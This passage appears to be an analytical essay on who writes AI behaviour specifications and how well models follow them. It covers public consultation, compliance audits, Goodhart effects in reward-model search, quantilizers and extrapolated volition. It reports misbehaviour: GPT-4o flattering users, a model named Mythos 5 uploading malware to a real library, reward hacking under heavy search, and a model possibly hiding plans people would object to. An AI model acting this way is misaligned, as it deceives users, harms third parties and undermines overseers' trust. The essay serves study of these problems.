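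The automated method has the same weakness as the two rules for the hospital. It favours wording that matches the rankings already collected, but several wordings may match them equally well and give different results in other cases. It also depends on how one model reads the document, so a sentence that improves GPT-5 Thinking's rankings might have no effect on a different model or on a person.

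### What OpenAI adopted and what it set aside

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, changes already in progress and risks that individual rankings couldn't reveal.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI's proposed wording refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the rule applies regardless of topic, politician or party. This makes the permission clearer without extending it much.

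OpenAI set aside two proposals, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI decided that the risk of mass individual targeting was too great. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed, saying it needed more research and better safeguards first.

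These decisions are easy to criticise as consultation that changes little, because the public helped clarify a policy the company already had but was overruled when it wanted a different one. But OpenAI had good reasons for them. A participant who approves of one persuasive letter to farmers isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a different letter to each of fifty million voters. OpenAI also points out that participants judged each response in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. The company could have explained the wider risk to participants and asked again. If they had still wanted tailored messages, it would at least have been overruling an informed opinion.

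OpenAI never showed participants its final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would recognise their views in them. It says that to find out, it would have to go back to people and ask about both the change and its effects on the model. This follow-up seems the most useful addition to the method, and it needn't be expensive, because a few hundred people could read a handful of sentences. OpenAI had already tried something similar. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

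Public input was also less likely to change a rule the higher its authority in the Model Spec. The most authoritative rules deal with matters such as catastrophic risks and physical harm, and users can't override them. The public therefore had most influence over defaults, which a dissatisfied user can often change. This is defensible, because one survey of a thousand people shouldn't loosen a rule about weapons. But consent matters most for the rules that bind everyone, and OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

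A specification can also be a set of measured preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to their choices. The researchers then simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen to reflect the population, and trained a model to prefer what the simulated assembly preferred. They reported that this reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new situations. The experiment is evidence that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It provides little evidence about the public's values, because language models played all the members of the assembly, and simulated respondents have been least accurate on moral questions. A developer could use the same method with a real assembly, but would still need to check that the model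 acts on the preferences it states.

### Who wrote the documents of 2026

The main 2026 documents setting out how AI models should behave drew far more on experts and employees than on surveys. Anthropic published its 84-page constitution for Claude in January. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including two Harvard legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official. One of the scholars, Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that its constitution, unlike a political one, doesn't derive its authority from the people it governs.

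There is no clear sign that public data shaped this document, which was published in January 2026. Anthropic had run its public constitution experiment more than two years earlier. Its interviews with Claude users and its survey of Americans finished only in December 2025, too late to have had much influence.

OpenAI used more public input, though employees still wrote its Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, product, legal and other departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, including forms, published criticism and its studies of public opinion. It doesn't say what share came from each source, and people who publish criticism of the Spec are not a random sample of the public.

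Microsoft published its "humanist AI code of conduct" on 14 September. The *Gazette* reports that the code rejects legal personhood for AI and requires models to let users turn them off, but its report doesn't mention any public consultation. In its constitution, Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". The two companies' assistants therefore give users different answers about the status of AI, a question the public has hardly voted on.

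### Expert drafting or public authority

The parts of a specification interact, which is the best argument for leaving the drafting to experts. A rule about political persuasion affects rules about honesty, privacy and following a user's instructions, and participants who judge one response at a time can't see this. Carlsmith thinks writing a constitution improves a model's character partly because it makes the company examine all the intended behaviour together, when different teams might otherwise have handled each part. OpenAI says it uses many reviewers because nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in mind. The public constitution experiment also supports leaving the drafting to experts, since its organisers doubted they could have trained their model without close help from the method's developers.

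This is a good argument about who should write the sentences, but it doesn't establish who should decide what they say. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that whoever shapes a model's constitution gains power over everyone who lives with its effects, and that a few private companies now have that power. He also thinks public opposition to AI will grow if companies keep making these decisions alone. Anthropic's own survey found low trust in AI companies, which gives him some support.

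Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country. Members would serve for two years after three months of briefings. They would select three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the drafts and the models trained on them but wouldn't choose the constitutions. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Other companies could ignore the council. Frazier expects few to give up government business and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

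Asking citizens to choose among documents rather than write them is a sensible division of labour. Unlike a survey participant answering twenty prompts, council members would have time to learn, and judging whole documents would let them consider how the rules fit together. Later councils could amend or replace their choices.

But people who only choose from a list depend on whoever writes it. If the best-written drafts all came from AI companies, the council might approve three company constitutions, and each company could adopt its own. Experts from government and industry would also write the briefings. Frazier's provision for public drafts helps somewhat, but few people could write a document as detailed as Anthropic's, and most of those people would be experts too. The council would also be entirely American, although people all over the world use the models. Frazier presents the plan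 as a sketch and expects it to have flaws.

A less ambitious arrangement would let the public vote on a few disputed rules. Experts would draft two or three precise versions of each rule, explain the consequences of each version, and publish their reasons if they rejected the result of the vote. Safety rules might still need protection from a narrow vote. This would not fully satisfy either side, but it would give people a say over the actual wording, which neither the 2023 experiment nor the 2025 study did.

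### How closely models follow the text

Public input into a document affects a model only as far as the model follows the document. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against three published texts: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and a set of 23 rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google's DeepMind. They divided the texts into 118 statements and tested each with 20 prompts written by GPT-4.1, or 2,360 prompts in all. A judge model then decided whether each response complied.

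Their main measure uses a company's own model to judge that company's responses against its own document, so the company has little basis for objecting to the standard. Anthropic's models complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

These figures suggest that, when the audit was done in 2025, publishing a rule was far from enough to ensure that a model followed it. They aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of compliance and violations. They also don't rank companies fairly, since each document makes different demands and Google's was written for another system. The audited models are now old, and their scores can't be applied to the models of 2026.

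Some of the failures came from the wording of the specification. Under one OpenAI statement, the assistant was supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. When prompts described someone who needed CPR, the models explained how to do it, and the judges marked the responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the narrow wording and missed its purpose. The mistake would be more serious in training than in an audit, because a model graded this way might learn to stop explaining CPR. To notice the problem, people would have had to see the rule applied to a case like this one, since they could approve of the general aim of preventing harm without noticing it.

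Training can also make a model break a clear rule. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, contrary to the Model Spec. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback. This is similar to the setting that made Anthropic's early models apologise.

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own tests, the Model Spec Evals, and says they show broad improvement in its models over time. It notes that part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and independent auditors have not yet confirmed the results.

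An audit may also miss behaviour that direct questions don't reveal. The *Gazette* describes a 2024 study from psychologist Mahzarin Banaji's laboratory in which users asked language models for career advice and hinted at their gender only by opening with "hi!!" or "yo". The models steered the apparent women towards nursing and teaching, and told them to ask for $9,000 less in salary. A model might do this even if it would condemn sex discrimination when asked. The study predates the documents of 2026, so it doesn't show how well they work, but they would need to pass this kind of test.

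A specification also may not cover every model a company runs. Carlsmith says that Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's main production models but not to all of its other models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that a company could publish an admirable specification for its public chatbot and follow a different one for a more powerful system that it uses internally for research or lobbying. An outside auditor who can test only the public chatbot wouldn't discover the difference.

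In the clearest recent failure, which Anthropic reported in the summer of 2026, its model Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The *Gazette* calls this arguably a breach of one of the constitution's hard constraints, the few rules meant to hold in all circumstances. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, told the Harvard audience that he couldn't say Claude would follow the constitution "100 percent of the time".

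Mythos 5 had wrongly convinced itself that it was working in a simulation of the internet, so it may have accepted the rule against causing such damage but concluded that the rule didn't apply. Clearer wording or a larger public vote wouldn't have corrected that belief. The drafters could add an instruction to treat every system as real unless someone has confirmed otherwise, but they would be responding to this incident, and the next mistaken belief may be about something else.

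## Whether elicited answers can guide a far more capable system

Suppose the drafters have written a good specification, and a system far more capable than its makers follows it. The system could compare thousands or millions of plans and carry out the one that scores best. The more plans it compares, the more the result depends on small errors in the score, because the top-scoring plans tend to be those whose scores the errors inflate.

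### The best of a thousand plans

In a hypothetical example, a model trained on people's answers scores 1,000 plans for running a hospital. Each plan's score is M = V + X, where V is the plan's real worth to people and X is an error that might come from misread questions, slanted wording or passing moods. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

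The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 4.6. Half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between plans and half from error, so a plan's true value is on average half its score, or about 2.3 for the winner. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

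A worth of 2.3 is still a good result. A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average and the best plan 3.24, so the system gets 71 per cent of what it could have achieved with perfect scores. If it searches a million plans, the winner's score rises to 6.9 and its worth to 3.4. With errors of this kind, a larger search finds better plans, even though the winner's score overstates its worth by more.

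### Rare, large errors

The result changes if a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary errors, one plan in a thousand has a hidden flaw that adds 20 points to its score without making it better. For example, the plan might falsify patient satisfaction records.

| Plans searched | Winner's worth with ordinary errors | Winner's worth with rare flaws as well |
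|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A search of ten plans will almost never include a flawed one. A search of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and when it does, a flawed plan nearly always scores highest. If there is only one flawed plan, it is on average no better than a plan picked at random. The average top score still rises to about 14.6, so someone who watched only the score would think the longer search had been a great success.

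Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, a longer search keeps finding larger ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assume that the errors are independent of the true values. They prove that if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields options worth no more on average than ones chosen without looking at the scores. If the errors have a light enough tail, the true value of the chosen options keeps rising, provided there is no upper limit to how good an option can be.

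The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that among the top-scoring options, higher scores can go with lower true value if the errors have a thick enough tail. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that choosing more selectively than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive even when scores and true values correlate at 0.99, and that choosing safely from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Data from people who change their own answers within a fortnight can't be that accurate.

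True value can also have a heavy tail. A few medical discoveries have done far more good than thousands of ordinary ones, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. But errors may depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the largest errors occur among the worst options, so the chosen option can become worse without limit. The falsified records could fit this case, since a hospital with terrible care has more to hide.

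### Tests on language models

Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. But they think the errors probably weren't independent of true value, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

They also prove that the usual training penalty for straying from a model's original behaviour can fail as a safeguard. If errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, a model could behave as before 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise give a response that is scored far too highly. Its average score would rise a great deal, but the penalty would be small because its behaviour had hardly changed.

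Selecting from more candidate answers has already made results worse in experiments. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a reward model pick one. As the number of answers increased, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512. On a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

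The researchers reduced the damage by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and took a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was atypical. Subtracting a penalty based on this error kept accuracy on the school problems at 81.1 per cent with 512 answers. On the reasoning problems, the same method reached 11.0 per cent, while ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer reached 22.1 per cent, so using the reward model there lowered accuracy.

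The researchers could see accuracy falling because mathematics problems have known answers. Khalaf and colleagues also found that true quality could rise and then fall. Their method for finding the best place to stop requires some examples scored for true quality, and they suggest using a stronger but more expensive judge to score them. If a system proposes plans that no available judge understands, developers can't calibrate it this way.

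### What holding back would buy

A system can also avoid extreme errors by not always taking the top-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed such a system, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it chooses at random from the top few per cent of a set of actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take them.

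In the hospital example, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 per cent of the 1,000 plans gets an average worth of about 1.2. With only ordinary errors, that is much less than the 2.3 from taking the top plan. With rare flaws, it is slightly more than the 1.0 from taking the top plan. The quantilizer is also much safer if a flawed plan would kill patients, because it chooses one about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the system that takes the top plan.

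A plan picked at random from all 1,000 would be flawed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the quantilizer multiplies that risk by ten. Taylor proves that, for any kind of harm, choosing from the top 10 per cent multiplies the expected harm by at most ten, and choosing from the top 1 per cent by at most a hundred. This guarantee holds even if designers don't know what the flaws are.

But the guarantee is only relative to ordinary actions, and it may not hold over a long series of decisions. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Quantilizers also give up much of what makes a very capable system attractive. If a person would think of a cure once in a million attempts, a system that draws from the top 1 per cent of human actions would choose it at most once in 10,000. Penalising unfamiliar answers has the same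 drawback, because it also penalises real breakthroughs.

### Outcomes nobody can picture

Answers can measure a plan's true worth badly, but for some outcomes people may have no settled judgement to measure. Turchin and Denkenberger report an example from Armstrong, in which a man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but will want, every year, to live until the next. The two wishes conflict only if he reaches a hundred and can go on living. A system that could stop ageing would have to decide which wish to respect.

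The hospital in the earlier example could ask the public about a patient about to agree to a painful operation, because people can imagine being that patient. A forty-year-old asked how he would feel at 180 can give an answer, but he has little basis for it. Collecting more answers from forty-year-olds wouldn't help, because both wishes fit everything they have said and done.

A strong search makes such cases more likely to matter. In ordinary life, people who smile are usually happy, so "make people smile" and "make people happy" fit much of the same data. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI trained to make people smile that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The example is crude, but a search for as many smiles as possible would lead away from situations where smiling and happiness go together, and toward those where the training data gave the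 least guidance about which of the two people had wanted.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Language models are trained on so much writing about human life that they might extend people's answers sensibly without developers asking people more questions. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a similar case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, so developers could use such a model's judgements as a specification. Nobody would have to list all the exceptions to "shorten the waiting list". He thought this made one part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had suggested, but he didn't claim it solved the whole problem.

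Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a highly capable AI to understand human values, and thought the difficulty lay in making it pursue those values. A model that predicts people would object to a plan could drop the plan or hide it.

Today's behaviour documents support Barnett's point about specification, but his critics' distinction matters more for a system that acts on its own. GPT-4o flattered users although its published specification prohibited this, and a better judge of flattery would have helped only if the developers had trained the model on that judge's verdicts. Even then, the judge would have to withstand a search for its mistakes. A judge that agrees with people on 999 of 1,000 plans is as good as most people, but the hospital example shows what can happen with the other plan.

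A related dispute is whether current training already produces good aims. According to *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that large language models are naturally aligned, and that more optimisation makes them follow people's intentions better. The post's author became more pessimistic after running tests based on self-reports from 22 models. Self-reports are weak evidence for either view, because a model can learn to describe good values as easily as anything else.

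### What people would want if they knew more

If people have no settled view of an outcome, a system could try to work out what view they would reach. Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and mistakenly asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request but leaves him without the diamond. Fred wants box B in the sense that it contains the diamond, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want "volition."

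Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everybody. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and consistent wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, consistent wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about, though he was unsure whether that rule belonged in the first version. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

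He intended this only as a starting procedure. Its first task would be to find out what procedure people would want in its place, and it could then rewrite or replace itself. He thought this safer than a fixed list of principles because the programmers might choose the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky imagined the AI working mainly from detailed models of people's minds, but survey answers could still be useful as a starting point and a check. He calls an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained. Researchers can test this. For example, they could predict what a patient would decide if he understood an operation, then explain the operation and see whether he decides as predicted. They could also ask people which changes in themselves they would regard as improvements, much as participants in Moral Graph Elicitation judged which values were wiser.

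These checks become less useful the further the extrapolation goes. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including by changes that most people now regard as progress. So if a predicted outcome horrifies people today, that doesn't prove the extrapolation has gone wrong. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might block real moral progress by vetoing everything shocking, or let a serious mistake through by tolerating shocks.

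One objection is that reflection may not lead to a single answer. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might settle on different results, each best by its own standard, and says this would be acceptable if the result was a good place to live. This concedes a lot, because the programmers' choice of procedure could then decide which future people get. The order in which people consider arguments might also matter, as it did when philosophers endorsed different principles depending on which dilemma they read first.

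Nobody knows how to carry out the procedure either. Yudkowsky says that his essay describes what he wants, not how to do it. Predicting what a person would think after fifty years of learning requires a theory of which changes count as learning and which count as damage or manipulation, and people disagree about that too.

The third difficulty is whose reflection counts. Yudkowsky would start with all living people, but he worries about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, who might not wish for what others would call rescue. He also accepts that if 80 per cent of humanity were selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to add a bill of rights because the programmers would then be imposing their morality on everyone. That is consistent, but it leaves minorities dependent on the programmers' off switch, and perhaps the Last Judge, for protection.

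### Would people accept the result?

Researchers can more easily ask whether people would accept such a procedure than work out what it would conclude. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans on ways of settling moral disagreement. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that abortion before the end of the first trimester was immoral, and 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Over 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

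Participants then rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy. The policy could come from an elected government, a team of world-class experts, a debate between well-meaning experts who disagree, or a very long period of thought. It could also be whatever maximises happiness, whatever most people consent to, or whatever the participant's friends and family agree with. On average, people approved of all seven, though they were closer to neutral about experts and about friends and family.

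Approval rose when the researchers described a future society of well-meaning people, smarter and better educated than anyone today. It fell when they said the method would reach the opposite of the participant's view, and fell further when that view was about abortion. Even then, average approval remained positive for every method except friends and family.

This is encouraging for proposals based on reflection, but people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and the sample wasn't nationally representative. Most participants expected each method to lead towards their own opinion. People who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, although the link was too weak to explain all the approval. It is also much easier to say that one would accept defeat on abortion in an imaginary society than to accept a real defeat.

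The researchers tested some of this in a follow-up published that October (Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, 2022). Changing the answer scale made little difference. Approval fell when they stressed that people have flaws, or said that those deciding held different moral or political views from the participant's. It also fell sharply when they replaced the wise people of the future with "benevolent AIs" described in almost the same words. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people seem willing to hand decisions to a procedure as long as trustworthy humans control it. That is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI does the extrapolating.

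A third survey of 1,000 Americans, which *Aligned with who* dates to March 2023, asked how to instruct a very capable AI serving as an assistant, a government adviser or a robot worker. Following the company's wishes was the least popular choice. Following the user's values was popular except for the government adviser. The most popular instruction was to consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believed would be best for society.

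This seems to conflict with the low trust in AI deciders, but the third survey described an AI that was very good at doing what its instructions intended, which removes much of the reason for distrust. The winning instruction also leaves "best for society" undefined, so supporters and opponents of abortion can both choose it and expect the AI to favor their side.

### Preferences or the norms of a role

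All these proposals start from what people want or would want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target because they don't capture the meaning of values such as dignity or friendship. They also argue that people may regard some goods as impossible to rank against each other, so a single utility function misrepresents their values. They propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

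A good accountant, for instance, keeps honest books, protects her client's secrets and refuses to help him cheat, even if he wants her to. She doesn't try to maximise his satisfaction with his life. An AI accountant built to follow the same norms would have less reason to search for extreme outcomes, because those norms mostly describe how to do a limited job. They also protect people outside the conversation, such as other taxpayers.

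Supporters of preferences can reply that a preference needn't be a passing wish. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. He includes everything a person might care about, even the distant future, so wanting dignity or an honest accountant also counts. Norms also need some justification, usually that people would be better off with them or would agree to them, which again appeals to people's preferences.

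That reply works better as a defence of the theory than as advice on what to measure, because no survey can record a preference that includes everything someone might care about. Researchers can still ask people what a medical assistant ought to do.

Existing norms aren't always good ones, though. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and within twenty years most preferred to tell them. A medical assistant built on the earlier norms would have hidden the diagnosis, and its designers would have had to ask patients what they wanted in order to discover the problem. Norms for human roles also assume human limits. It is acceptable for a doctor to gently encourage a hesitant patient to accept treatment because she sees perhaps twenty people a day and other doctors may advise differently. If one system gave the same encouragement to a hundred million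 patients, it could change how a whole country thinks about dying, and no existing medical norm covers that.
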